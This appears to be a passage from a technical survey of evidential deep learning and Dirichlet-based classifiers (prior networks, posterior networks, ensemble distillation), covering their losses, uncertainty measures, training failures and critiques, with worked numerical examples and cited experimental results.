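The second proposition shows that the loss rewards evidence for the right answer, but the loss sets no upper limit on that evidence. Adding evidence for the correct class always reduces the error, and the penalty ignores that class. Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, object that this encourages excessive evidence. The training log in Sensoy's online demonstration, *Quantifying Classification Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, fits their objection. Between the 20th and the 50th epoch, accuracy on the MNIST test digits stayed at 98.8%, but the average evidence for correctly classified digits rose from 47 to 56. An uncertainty mass from such a network therefore depends partly on when training stopped.

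The third proposition covers only the wrong class with the most evidence. Suppose the first class is correct and the parameters are (1, 10, 2). Removing the misleading evidence for the third class gives (1, 10, 1), but the error rises from 1.47 to 1.54 because the second class now has a larger share of the total. The penalty also rises, from 1.92 to 2.29. Reducing the evidence for the second class would lower both the error and the penalty, so the loss still rewards the most important correction, but not every removal of misleading evidence.

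All three propositions also assume that training can freely adjust the parameters for one image. In a real network, the same weights produce the evidence for every image, so improving the output for one can make another worse. The propositions also do not cover images unlike the training data. The loss never involves such images, so experiments are needed to determine whether the network assigns them low evidence.

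### The original experiments

Sensoy and colleagues compared their method with six others. One was an ordinary softmax network. Another used *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of the network and averages the predictions from several runs. The third was a *deep ensemble*, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. The other three were *Bayesian neural networks*, which give each weight a probability distribution instead of a single value.

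On MNIST, the evidential network was 99.3% accurate, and the others were between 99.1% and 99.5%. The second dataset, CIFAR-10, contains small colour photographs in ten classes. A larger evidential LeNet, trained on five of the classes (dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks), classified 83% of the test images correctly, compared with 76% for softmax and 84% for the two best methods. These figures count a prediction with u = 1 as a mistake, although the network has in effect declined to answer. The evidential output therefore reduced accuracy little or not at all, and it needed only one network and one pass.

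They next tested selective classification, in which the network abstains when u is above a threshold. As they lowered the threshold, accuracy on the remaining MNIST digits rose to 100%, and accuracy on the photographs also improved. This is the paper's most direct evidence that u is informative. But they plot accuracy against the threshold only for their own method, and the plot doesn't show how many images the network still classifies. In Sensoy's demonstration, the average evidence at the end of training was 56 for correctly classified test digits and 2.6 for misclassified ones, which correspond to uncertainty masses of about 0.15 and 0.79.

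Sensoy and colleagues tested the networks on unfamiliar inputs by showing the MNIST networks images of letters and the CIFAR networks images from the five classes left out of training (aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer). None of the available classes was correct, so the ideal output was an equal probability for each. The evidential network came much closer to this than the other methods on both datasets, and Sensoy and colleagues describe its success at detecting unfamiliar inputs as unprecedented.

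Sensoy and colleagues compared the methods by the entropy of their predicted class probabilities rather than by u, because the other methods have no uncertainty mass. This was fair to the other methods, but entropy depends only on the projected probabilities, so it can't distinguish ignorance from conflict. The result shows that the evidential network's probabilities were more even on unfamiliar images, but not that u was the better signal.

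The plots also cover only the unfamiliar images, so a network that gave even probabilities for every image would look perfect on them. Evidential networks do tend towards even probabilities. In the ten-class example, the opinion has 38% of the maximum entropy despite a belief of 0.8 in one class. A fairer test would compare the entropy of predictions on familiar and unfamiliar images, as the AUROC does.

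Their last experiment used *adversarial examples*, images altered slightly to mislead a classifier. They generated these images with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the loss. On the altered digits, the dropout network was the most accurate, but it was confident even when wrong. The evidential network made more mistakes, but its predictions had high entropy when it made them. It was also less confident in its errors than the other methods on the photographs. They left out the deep ensemble because its training had already included adversarial examples. The evidential network is thus better at signalling that an attack may have succeeded than at resisting it. However, this attack was not designed to keep the network's uncertainty low, and someone who knew how the network worked could search for changes that also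 raise the evidence for the wrong class.

Later tests have been less favourable. Tang and colleagues reran the method on all ten CIFAR-10 classes as a baseline for their own, and found that an ensemble of five networks detected unfamiliar images better, with an average AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.82. In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) tested the method on artificial data and found that its probabilities matched the observed frequencies reasonably well. However, its uncertainty did not consistently reflect the lack of evidence far from the training data, and neither did that of the other deep-learning methods they tested.

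### How much subjective logic remains

Evidential deep learning uses subjective logic's opinions, their mapping to Dirichlet distributions, and their projected probabilities. It doesn't use fusion, trust discounting, multiplication, deduction or abduction, because a single network produces only one opinion per image and has no others to combine it with. Disputes about whether those operators give the right amount of uncertainty therefore don't affect the method in this form. Base rates strongly affect the results in Jøsang's medical examples, but here each class's base rate is always 1/K, even if one class is far rarer than the others.

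Most of the choices that determine the size of u also come from outside the theory. Chen and colleagues note that subjective logic does not require a prior weight equal to the number of classes, the variance term or the penalty. It also does not specify how a network should learn evidence. When an analyst records eight successes and two failures, the evidence is a count that someone else can check. The evidence of 56 for an MNIST digit is instead a product of the loss, the penalty and the length of training, and calling it evidence is an interpretation.

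Some later variants use more of subjective logic. Gao and colleagues describe one that can also assign belief to sets of classes, as in a hyper-opinion. They describe another that calculates dissonance, so it can treat images near the boundary between two classes differently from unfamiliar images.

The machine learning conference that accepted the 2018 paper published its reviews (NeurIPS, 2018). Two of the three reviewers were enthusiastic, and one of them singled out the experiments with adversarial examples. The third found the experiments rigorous but the novelty too low, and asked why the method needed evidence theory, since a Bayesian can use a Dirichlet distribution without it. Mathematically, this reviewer is right about a single network. As with opinions built from counts, a prior and an ordinary Bayesian update give the same result, and the loss would be the same without the vocabulary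 of opinions.

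## Prior networks and posterior networks

The evidential loss is computed only on the training images, so low evidence on images unlike them is at best a side effect of training. Prior networks and posterior networks also output a Dirichlet distribution, but they deal with unfamiliar inputs directly. Prior networks are trained on examples of such inputs. Posterior networks estimate how dense the training data are around an input and output little evidence where the data are sparse.

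### Training on unfamiliar inputs

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, separate three sources of uncertainty. *Data uncertainty* is aleatoric. *Model uncertainty* concerns the network's weights, which a finite training set leaves partly undetermined. *Distributional uncertainty* arises when an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Bayesian methods usually treat it as part of model uncertainty, since networks with different plausible weights should disagree about a strange input. Malinin and Gales give it a factor of its own:

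P(class | x) = ∫∫ P(class | p) · f(p | x, θ) · f(θ | data) dp dθ

Here x is the input, p is a list of class probabilities, and θ is the set of weights. The three factors represent data, distributional and model uncertainty, in that order. A prior network outputs the middle factor as a Dirichlet distribution. Malinin and Gales use a single set of trained weights, which leaves out model uncertainty.

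For a clear image, a prior network should output a distribution with a sharp peak in one corner, where a single class has nearly all the probability. For a familiar but ambiguous image, the sharp peak should be in the centre, and for an unfamiliar image the distribution should be flat. A softmax network can only give roughly equal probabilities in both of the last two cases.

A prior network computes its Dirichlet parameters as exponentials of its scores, αₖ = exp(zₖ), so the mean αₖ/S is the softmax output. Any softmax network therefore already defines a Dirichlet distribution, but ordinary training leaves its strength S undetermined, because adding the same constant to every score changes S without changing the softmax output.

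Training therefore needs a target for the whole distribution, which the researcher sets by hand. In the 2019 version, the target for a training image has parameter β + 1 for the correct class and 1 for every other, with β around 100. The target for an unfamiliar image, or *outlier*, has parameter 1 for every class. With ten classes and β = 100, u should be 10/110 = 0.09 on training images and 1 on outliers. The loss is the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between output and target on the training images, plus a weighted average on the outliers. The outliers can come from another dataset or from a generative model that produces inputs just outside the training data.

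### Forward and reverse divergence

The KL divergence depends on the order of its two distributions. The 2018 paper used the *forward* divergence, KL(target ‖ output), which is large if the output has little density where the target has a lot. The *reverse* divergence, KL(output ‖ target), is large if the output has density where the target has almost none.

The choice between the forward and reverse losses matters when classes overlap. Suppose there are two classes, β is 100, and images of a certain kind are split evenly between them. Half of these images have the target Beta(101, 1) and half have Beta(1, 101). The forward loss pulls the output towards an even mixture of the two targets, which has a peak at each end and almost no density between them. The closest single Beta distribution is about Beta(0.21, 0.21), which is also concentrated at the ends. The reverse loss averages the logarithms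 of the target densities, which is equivalent to averaging their parameters, and gives Beta(51, 51), a narrow peak at 0.5. Both distributions have a mean of 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.42 with the forward loss and 0.05 with the reverse loss.

The narrow peak is the right output for a familiar, ambiguous image. The forward loss gives such an image a strength of 0.42, below the 2 of the flat distribution for outliers, so the image seems less familiar than an outlier. Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, observed this on artificial data with three overlapping classes, where networks trained with the forward loss showed more epistemic uncertainty along the class boundaries than outside the data. The forward loss also led to more classification errors on CIFAR-10, with an error rate of 14.7%, compared with 7.5% for the reverse loss and 8.0%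 for an ordinary network. The forward version needs an additional cross-entropy loss to classify competitively.

Even with the reverse loss, S can only indicate whether an input resembles the training data or the outliers, not how much data there is. In the two-class example, the target strength is 102 for every familiar image, and it would still be 102 with a thousand times as many training images.

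Malinin and Gales also used adversarial examples as outliers. The target distribution for these images favoured the correct class but was much wider than for ordinary images. They then tested the network against an attacker who knew the detection method and tried to change the prediction without changing the uncertainty. This was a harder test than the attack in the original evidential experiments. They measured the attacker's joint success at fooling the classifier and escaping detection, with a maximum score of 0.5. After 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10, the attacker scored 0.25 against the prior network and 0.5 against the other defences. The prior network's advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

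### The choice of outliers

A prior network can learn to recognise the outliers in its training set without recognising others. Malinin and Gales trained one on CIFAR-100, with a different collection of object photographs as outliers. It perfectly distinguished pictures of scenes from images of its training classes, but its AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images was only 0.58, compared with 0.77 for an ensemble of five networks. They attribute the low score to the classifier and the outlier set, not to the loss.

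In *Posterior Network*, Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) trained prior networks on MNIST digits with different sets of outliers. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, another ranking score on which 100% is perfect. The network trained with random noise as outliers scored 72% on pictures of clothing and 54% on Japanese characters. With the clothing pictures as outliers, it scored 100% on clothing but only 78% on the characters.

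They raise two objections of principle to training on outliers: no finite set of outliers can represent everything outside the training data, and people who deploy a classifier often don't know which strange inputs it will meet. A defender can reply that people sometimes do know those inputs. A hospital, for example, can collect blurred scans or images of the wrong body part, and it would be wasteful not to train on them.

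Another objection is that nothing limits the Dirichlet parameters of a prior network on inputs outside its training data, so the total evidence can far exceed the number of training examples. The parameters can also fall below one, where the density concentrates at the corners of the simplex. Evidential networks keep the parameters at one or above by adding 1 to non-negative evidence, but nothing limits their total evidence on such inputs either.

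### From density to pseudo-counts

The alternative from Charpentier and colleagues uses no outliers. A *posterior network* starts from a fixed prior, as in ordinary Bayesian updating, and adds *pseudo-counts* that depend on how common similar training examples are:

αₖ = 1 + N · P(k) · P(z | k)

N is the number of training examples, P(k) is the share of them in class k, and z is a short list of features that the network extracts from the input. P(z | k) is the density of class k at z. The pseudo-counts serve as evidence, so u = K/S as before.

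The network computes the parameters in three steps:

1. An *encoder*, which can be any standard image network without its final layer, turns the input into the features z.
2. For each class, a *normalising flow* gives the density at z. A flow transforms a simple density, such as a bell curve, into a more complicated one through a series of reversible steps, so the total probability remains one.
3. The network multiplies each density by the number of training examples in that class and adds the prior.

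A small example has 600 training images of class A, 400 of class B, and a single feature. The two class densities are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 0 for A and 4 for B.

| Feature z | Pseudo-counts for A / B | Dirichlet parameters | u | P(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (near A) | 211 / 0.35 | (212, 1.35) | 0.009 | 0.994 |
| 2 (halfway) | 32.4 / 21.6 | (33.4, 22.6) | 0.036 | 0.596 |
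| 8 (far from both) | 0.00 / 0.05 | (1.00, 1.05) | 0.974 | 0.487 |

The halfway input is ambiguous but familiar, so its class probabilities are fairly even and u is low. The far input has almost no evidence. A classifier that only compared the two densities would assign it to class B with near certainty, because it is improbable under both classes, but much more so under A.

The densities have to be normalised for this to work. Over the whole range of z, the pseudo-counts for A integrate to 600 and those for B to 400. Charpentier and colleagues call this total a certainty budget. Training raises the density around the training examples, which forces it down elsewhere, so the network can learn to be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs without being trained on any. When they removed the flows, the detection score on a set of sensor readings dropped from 89% to 31%.

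But the budget limits only the total, not the pseudo-count at any one point. If the encoder shrank all distances between inputs by a factor of ten, the densities would be ten times as high, and the input near A would have 2,112 pseudo-counts, although there are only 1,000 training images. With six features, the same shrinkage would multiply the densities by a million. The value of u therefore depends on both the data and the scale of the features. The network normalises the encoder's output, which stabilises the overall scale but doesn't control how tightly each class clusters.

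The method also depends on the encoder. Earlier attempts to estimate the density of raw images sometimes failed to distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones, so the method estimates the density of a few learned features instead. If the encoder maps an unfamiliar image to the same features as a familiar one, the estimated density is high and the network makes a wrong prediction with high confidence.

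### A single density for all classes

Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, replace the separate class densities with a single one. By Bayes' rule, P(k)·P(z | k) equals P(z)·P(k | z), so the network can learn the overall density P(z) with one flow and the class probabilities P(k | z) with an ordinary softmax layer. The parameters become

αₖ = 1 + N_H · P(z) · P(k | z)

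This greatly reduces computation when there are many classes, and it separates the amount of evidence from how that evidence is divided among the classes. The constant N_H replaces the number of training examples. Charpentier and colleagues found that the method worked better when N_H increased with the number of features. N_H is therefore a setting to tune, which weakens the interpretation of pseudo-counts as observations. The same scheme works for predicting quantities and counts, with other distributions in place of the Dirichlet.

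Charpentier and colleagues prove that, for almost any input, the density goes to zero as the input is multiplied by ever larger numbers. The proof assumes an encoder built from ReLU units and some mild conditions on the encoder and the density. This is an advantage over ordinary ReLU networks, which become more confident far from the data. However, pixel values have a fixed range, and the guarantee applies only to inputs far outside it, so it does not cover a normal photograph of an unknown object. They also acknowledge that a network trained to recognise shapes will probably miss a change of colour, because its features need not contain information about colour.

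Several of these networks can form an ensemble by adding their pseudo-counts and including the prior once. This is cumulative fusion, though the paper doesn't use the term. Jøsang reserves cumulative fusion for independent evidence, but these networks learned from the same training data. By his standard, the ensemble should use averaging fusion, and adding the pseudo-counts overstates the evidence.

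### The loss and its variational reading

Posterior networks minimise the expected cross-entropy minus a bonus for entropy:

ψ(S) − ψ(α_c) − λ · H(Dirichlet)

Sensoy and colleagues had considered the first part as a loss and rejected it because it led to excessive belief masses. H is the *differential entropy* of the output distribution. It is highest when the distribution is flat, so the bonus discourages needless evidence. For the parameters (5, 2, 1), H is −1.72, compared with −0.69 for the flat distribution over three classes.

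This loss also has a Bayesian derivation. *Variational inference* approximates a posterior distribution by the closest member of a simpler family. With a flat prior and λ = 1, its usual loss differs from the one above only by a constant. *A Variational Dirichlet Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2018) was an early application of this approach to Dirichlet networks.

*Being Bayesian about Categorical Probability* (2020) develops a method called *belief matching*. Each image's class probabilities are unknown and have a Dirichlet prior, and the image's label is one observation. Bayes' rule then adds 1 to the parameter of the labelled class. With a flat prior over three classes, the target for an image of the first class is a Dirichlet with parameters (2, 1, 1), so the uncertainty u is 0.75. The target is very cautious because the method treats each image as a separate case with a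 single observation.

A smaller λ gives each label more weight, because the target then adds 1/λ to the labelled class instead of 1. With λ = 0.01, the target is (101, 1, 1), the same as for a prior network with β = 100. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, later proved that the two losses are equivalent in general, except for the term for outliers. Charpentier and colleagues set λ to 0.00001, which makes each label count as 100,000 observations, so the density must be the main limit on the evidence in their network.

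### Distilling an ensemble

A Dirichlet network can also learn its distribution from other networks. Each member of a deep ensemble gives its own class probabilities for an image, and the disagreement between members measures epistemic uncertainty. Ordinary *distillation* trains one network to reproduce the members' average prediction, which loses the disagreement. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) instead trains a prior network to reproduce the spread of their predictions as well.

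The researcher first trains the ensemble and records the probabilities that each member gives for each training image. The new network then outputs a Dirichlet distribution for each image, and training maximises the density of this distribution at the recorded probabilities. Suppose there are two classes, and four members give one of them the probabilities 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The best-fitting distribution is about Beta(2.3, 2.3). If they give 0.48, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.52, it is about Beta(500, 500). Ordinary distillation would output 0.5 in both cases.

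Fitting the recorded probabilities is equivalent, on average, to using the forward divergence. Malinin and Gales consider the forward divergence appropriate here because the ensemble supplies samples from the target distribution, not only a label. But training converges poorly with very many classes. *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (2021) addresses this problem. According to *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (2025), the 2021 method first calculates a single Dirichlet distribution from the ensemble's outputs, then trains the new network to match that distribution using the reverse divergence.

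*Generalized Bayesian Posterior Expectation Distillation for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) applies the same loss to a Bayesian ensemble of around 100,000 networks. It trains the new network while generating the ensemble, so the whole ensemble doesn't have to fit in memory.

Distillation gives the Dirichlet distribution a clearer meaning than a hand-set β, because anyone can check it against the disagreement of actual networks. Training the ensemble still takes a lot of computation, and distillation reduces computation only when the system is in use. The new network learns the members' disagreement only from the images in the distillation set, so it may not reproduce their disagreement on very different inputs.

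### Three measures of epistemic uncertainty

Researchers use several numbers to summarise the uncertainty of a Dirichlet output. The uncertainty mass u depends only on the strength S. The differential entropy H measures how widely the density spreads. *Mutual information* is the entropy of the average class probabilities minus the average entropy of the class probabilities:

MI = H(mean of p) − mean of H(p)

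The first term is the total uncertainty about the class, and the second is the part that would remain if the class probabilities were known. The difference is thus how much one would learn about the next label, on average, from being told the true probabilities. For a Dirichlet distribution it has the closed form

MI = Σ mₖ · [ψ(αₖ + 1) − ψ(S + 1) − ln mₖ], where mₖ = αₖ/S

These measures can disagree about which of two outputs is more uncertain. The table applies them to four outputs for a question with two answers:

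| Output | Evidence for / against | u | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0 / 0 | 1 | 0.193 | 0 |
| Beta(10, 1) | 9 / 0 | 0.182 | 0.038 | −1.40 |
| Beta(8, 8) | 7 / 7 | 0.125 | 0.030 | −0.69 |
| Beta(0.21, 0.21) | none possible | none | 0.46 | −1.9 |

Beta(10, 1) is more uncertain than Beta(8, 8) when measured by u or mutual information, because it is based on less evidence. It is less uncertain when measured by differential entropy, because that measure, like Wang and Singh's, also accounts for conflict in the evidence.

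The disagreement is much greater for parameters below one. The last row is the output that the forward loss favours for a familiar, ambiguous image. It has more than twice the mutual information of the flat distribution but far lower differential entropy. No opinion corresponds to this output, because that would require negative evidence.

Malinin and Gales found a reversal of this kind in a prior network trained on MNIST digits. They tested whether it could distinguish the digits from characters of other alphabets. Without noise, mutual information and differential entropy both had an AUROC of at least 0.99. They then added strong random noise to the images in training and testing, which made the digits hard to tell apart. Differential entropy still had an AUROC of 0.998, but mutual information fell to 0.22, far below chance, so it was usually higher for the familiar digits than for the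 unfamiliar characters. The forward loss probably explains this, because noisy digits are familiar but ambiguous inputs, for which it favours parameters below one.

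## What goes wrong in training evidential networks

With five or ten classes, the evidential output lowered accuracy only a little, but with 100 classes it can lower it a great deal. In *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, Pandey and Yu (2023) combined ReLU with the expected squared error, as in the original method, and trained the network on CIFAR-100. It classified only 36% of the test images correctly, compared with 76% for a softmax network, even though they left out the penalty on misleading evidence. With the penalty at its full original weight, accuracy fell to 1%, which is no better than guessing.

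### The zero-evidence region

Pandey and Yu trace the problem to training images for which the network outputs no evidence at all. Training adjusts a network's weights according to the *gradient*, which measures how the loss changes when an output changes. The loss depends on the raw score zₖ only through the evidence eₖ, so the gradient has two factors:

∂L/∂zₖ = ∂L/∂eₖ × ∂eₖ/∂zₖ

For the log loss, ln S − ln α_c, the first factor is 1/S − 1/α_c for the correct class and 1/S for every other class. With ten classes and no evidence, it is 1/10 − 1 = −0.9 for the correct class, which is a strong signal to add evidence. The second factor depends on the *activation function*, which turns scores into evidence. There are three common choices:

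- ReLU, max(0, z), has a slope of 1 for positive scores and 0 for all others.
- Softplus, ln(1 + exp(z)), has a slope of 1/(1 + exp(−z)).
- The exponential, exp(z), has a slope equal to the evidence itself.

In all three cases, the slope goes to zero as the evidence does. Pandey and Yu prove that an image with zero evidence for every class therefore produces no gradient, whatever its label, with any of the three original candidate losses. But only ReLU can output exactly zero, so with the other two functions the gradients become very small but don't vanish.

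The table shows the gradient for the correct class when all ten scores are equal:

| All scores | Softmax | ReLU | Softplus | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.9 | −0.15 | −0.149 | −0.894 |
| −1 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.184 | −0.242 |
| −5 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.006 | −0.006 |

A softmax network learns equally fast from all three images because its output doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores. The evidential networks learn most slowly from the image for which they have the least evidence.

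Pandey and Yu recommend the exponential activation because its slope at a score z is 1 + exp(z) times that of softplus. But this ratio approaches 1 as the score falls, so the advantage disappears where the evidence is almost zero. The exponential is more useful for correcting large mistakes. If a ten-class network outputs 1,000 units of evidence for one wrong class and none for the others, the gradient for that class is 0.99 with the exponential but 0.001 with ReLU or softplus.

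The problem appeared in an experiment that trained two small networks on four handwritten digits. The softmax network soon classified all four correctly. The evidential network, with ReLU and no penalty, learned two of them and output zero evidence for the other two. Its accuracy was still 50% after 100 iterations.

An image can enter this region because the loss removes evidence for the wrong classes before the network has found any for the right one. The penalty adds to this effect, since it is meant to shrink the evidence for misclassified images to zero. But the network can't learn from the label of an image that has zero evidence. The image can still leave the region, because the network uses the same weights for all images and learning from others can raise its scores again. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (Pandey, Choi and Yu, 2025) describes the effect more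 mildly, as a "learning freeze" that depends on the activation function.

### A term that restores the gradient

Pandey and Yu's remedy is to add a term that rewards evidence for the correct class when the uncertainty mass is high:

−u · ln e_c

The gradient is calculated with u held fixed. When the evidence e_c is the exponential of the score z_c, ln e_c equals z_c, so the term adds −u to the gradient. For the image with scores of −5, u is 0.993, and the gradient changes from −0.006 to about −1. For the image with scores of 5, u is 0.007, and the term has almost no effect.

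They tested the term on CIFAR-100 with the log loss and different penalty weights λ. The softmax network's accuracy was 75.7%, and the evidential networks had the following accuracies, in percent:

| λ | ReLU | Softplus | Exponential | Exponential with the added term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.7 | 73.9 | 76.3 | 76.3 |
| 0.01 | 54.2 | 75.6 | 76.0 | 76.1 |
| 0.1 | 20.3 | 75.7 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 37.6 | 2.6 | 68.6 |

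Most of the improvement comes from replacing ReLU and the squared error. With the exponential, the log loss and a small λ, an evidential network already matches softmax, and the new term adds little. The term matters much more when the penalty is strong. At λ = 1, the exponential network assigned an uncertainty mass of at least 0.99 to 48,318 of the 50,000 training images without the term, but to only 30 with it.

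Softplus was more accurate than the exponential at λ = 0.1 and λ = 1, so the results also don't support a general preference for the exponential, although Pandey and Yu's analysis favours it.

The 2025 paper extends the remedy to other activation functions by using −u·z_c as the added term and applying it only while z_c is negative. It also introduces an activation function that is exponential for negative scores and linear for positive ones, so that large scores don't produce enormous evidence. On four image datasets, the added term raised accuracy by 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points, whether the activation function was softplus, the exponential or the new one.

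The gains were much larger with few training examples. Pandey and colleagues adapted a pretrained image network to CIFAR-100 using five images per class. With the exponential, the added term raised accuracy from 49% to 77%, and with only one image per class it raised accuracy from 37% to 47%. These comparisons include only evidential networks. They also use a penalty weight of λ = 1, and networks without the term had done badly at that weight on the full dataset too. A smaller penalty might have achieved part of the gain.

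Better accuracy also doesn't guarantee better probabilities. Pandey and colleagues measured the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. At λ = 1 on CIFAR-100, the network without the term had an accuracy of 34%, but its calibration error was only 1.6% because its confidence was low too. With the term, accuracy was about 70%, but the calibration error was 26% because the network's confidence was far below its accuracy.

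### How strong the penalty should be

The original squared-error loss is especially sensitive to the penalty because the loss can't exceed 2, while the penalty has no upper limit. Its training signal also weakens as the number of classes grows. At zero evidence, adding evidence for the correct class lowers the squared-error loss at a rate of 0.19 per unit with ten classes, but only 0.02 with 100. For the log loss, the rates are 0.9 and 0.99. In Pandey and Yu's tests on CIFAR-100, a network with the exponential activation and the squared-error loss had an accuracy of 76% without the penalty, 43% at λ = 0.001 and 1% at λ = 0.01.

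When the activation function is ReLU, the penalty also corrects large errors less strongly than small ones. If one of ten classes has misleading evidence and λ = 1, the penalty's gradient is 0.55 for one unit of that evidence but only 0.009 for 1,000. A stronger penalty therefore does little about the worst errors, while it pushes evidence towards zero on images where it is already weak. With an exponential activation, the gradient is also 0.55 for one unit but rises to 8.9 for 1,000.

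Without any penalty, evidence can grow until u is useless. Pandey and colleagues trained a network to restore damaged photographs of faces by choosing among 1,024 stored image components. Without the penalty, u stayed between about 0.0015 and 0.005 even when the network chose wrongly. Those values correspond to roughly 200,000 to 680,000 units of evidence. With λ = 0.01, the network's choices were more accurate when u was lower. The penalty also helped under adversarial attack on CIFAR-100. Without it, u stayed low as the attack grew stronger and accuracy fell. A larger λ raised u on the altered images but also reduced accuracy.

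Shen and colleagues examined a related setting in prior networks, posterior networks and belief matching. In these methods, λ controls how strongly training pulls the whole distribution, including the evidence for the correct class, towards the flat one, so its values aren't comparable with those above. Each label counts as 1/λ observations, so with ten classes the target u for a clear image is 0.5 at λ = 0.1, 0.09 at 0.01, 0.01 at 0.001 and 0.001 at 0.0001.

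Shen and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with each of these four weights and tested them on four sets of unfamiliar images. Smaller weights always gave a higher average AUROC. They conclude that a very large evidence target for familiar images helps to separate them from unfamiliar ones. A change in scale alone wouldn't alter the AUROC, so training must also have changed how the evidence for familiar images compares with the evidence for unfamiliar ones.

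This result is compatible with Pandey and colleagues' tests, where some penalty was needed. The smallest weight Shen and colleagues tried was still above zero, and the AUROC can be high even when every value of u is tiny. A small weight is thus a reasonable choice for ranking inputs, but it makes u harder to interpret for any one input.

### Weighting by Fisher information

Another proposal changes how much each part of the loss counts. Chen and colleagues describe I-EDL, a method from 2023 that uses *Fisher information* to assess how informative the evidence from each training example is. Fisher information measures how strongly a distribution responds to a small change in a parameter. For parameter αₖ of a Dirichlet distribution, it is

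ψ₁(αₖ) − ψ₁(S)

where ψ₁ is the derivative of the digamma function. With ten classes and no evidence, this is 1.54 for every class. If one class then receives 40 units of evidence, its value falls to 0.004, because one more unit would hardly change the distribution. Weighting the squared error by Fisher information therefore directs training towards classes with little evidence.

Such weighting can't move an image out of the zero-evidence region if the activation function is ReLU, because the slope there is zero and multiplying it by any weight still gives zero. Shen and colleagues ran their own tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and found no significant difference between Fisher weighting, the original evidential method and belief matching in detecting unfamiliar images or in selective classification.

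### Freeing the prior weight

Chen and colleagues remove parts of the method. Their first version, R-EDL (2024), relaxes some of the original settings. Their extended version, Re-EDL, lets the researcher choose the prior weight W instead of setting it to the number of classes. It also drops the variance term and the penalty from the loss, leaving only the squared error of the projected probabilities.

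The reason for freeing W is that it controls whether a prediction depends more on the amount of evidence or on its proportions. The table compares two images that have the same proportions of evidence, with ten classes and equal base rates:

| Evidence for the first / second class | W | P of the first class | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 / 10 | 10 | 0.683 | 0.167 |
| 4 / 1 | 10 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 40 / 10 | 1 | 0.786 | 0.020 |
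| 4 / 1 | 1 | 0.683 | 0.167 |

The first image has twice the projected probability of the second when W = 10, but the two probabilities are much closer when W = 1, because the proportions matter more. Chen and colleagues argue that fixing W at the number of classes can give highly counterintuitive results, as Jøsang had argued for counts.

A smaller W also strengthens the weak gradient from the squared error. With 100 classes and no evidence, the loss falls at a rate of 0.02 per unit of correct evidence if W = 100, but at about 2 if W = 1. This could help a network learn many classes, though the slope of the activation function still multiplies the gradient.

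Chen and colleagues drop the variance term because it rewards the network for making its distribution ever narrower, which can worsen overconfidence. They also drop the penalty because it makes the amount of evidence less informative. Pandey and colleagues consider the penalty essential for correcting misleading evidence. The disagreement is partly about the rest of the loss, since Chen and colleagues trained without the variance term, while Pandey and colleagues mostly used the log loss.

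The simplification makes u harder to interpret. The remaining loss depends only on the projected probabilities, not directly on the width of the distribution. Suppose there are two classes and the labels of a certain kind of image are evenly split. The best projected probability is 0.5, which a network can reach with one unit of evidence for each class or with 1,000. The loss is the same in both cases, so it favors neither a high u nor a low one. With more classes, a confident prediction still requires a low u, but u is then a by-product of training an ordinary classifier with a different output function.

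### Tuning W and λ on a validation score

Researchers can choose W and λ by training with several values and keeping those that score best on held-out data. This is legitimate if the aim is only to flag inputs for a person to check, since any warning score needs a threshold chosen in much the same way. But the tuned u is hard to interpret as a share of missing evidence. In the sweep on CIFAR-10, the target for a clear image went from 0.5 to 0.001 even though the training images stayed the same.

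Statisticians also estimate the strength of a prior from data, as de Campos and Benavoli do, but their evidence consists of actual observations, so W has a fixed unit. A network's evidence has no fixed unit. The first and last rows of the table above give the same opinion because their evidence and W differ by the same factor of ten. A network can rescale its evidence to match a change in W by rescaling its final layer if it uses ReLU, or by shifting its scores if it uses the exponential. So W can affect how training proceeds with Re-EDL's loss, but we can't tell from a good validation score how many observations the prior is worth.

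The score used for tuning also matters, because accuracy on familiar images is a poor predictor of whether u will rise on unfamiliar ones. An AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images measures this directly, but computing it requires examples of such images, which evidential networks were supposed not to need. The chosen settings may then work better on those kinds of images than on others, as happened with the outliers used to train prior networks, so a fair test needs kinds of unfamiliar images that were not used in tuning.

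## The case that the learned uncertainty is not epistemic

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as a classifier sees more relevant data. Several critics argue that the usual evidential losses can't ensure this, however carefully researchers choose the activation function, W and λ, because each training image comes with only a single label and no target value for uncertainty.

### One label per input

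Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, distinguish three levels: the label, the class probabilities, and the distribution over those probabilities. Labels are random draws from the class probabilities, so a network can learn the probabilities from them. To learn a Dirichlet distribution the same way, it would need draws from that distribution, meaning several different lists of class probabilities for the same image. Such data can't exist, because each image has only one true list. The Dirichlet distribution describes what someone knows about that list, which depends on the observer as well as the image. Bengs et al. conclude that learning the Dirichlet distribution has to be Bayesian and start from a prior, which influences how much uncertainty remains.

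Evidence is easier to measure for a coin, because someone can toss it repeatedly and count the results. A training set usually contains each image once, so the network has to treat similar images as further tosses of the same coin. The labels don't determine how many of those similar images should be included as evidence.

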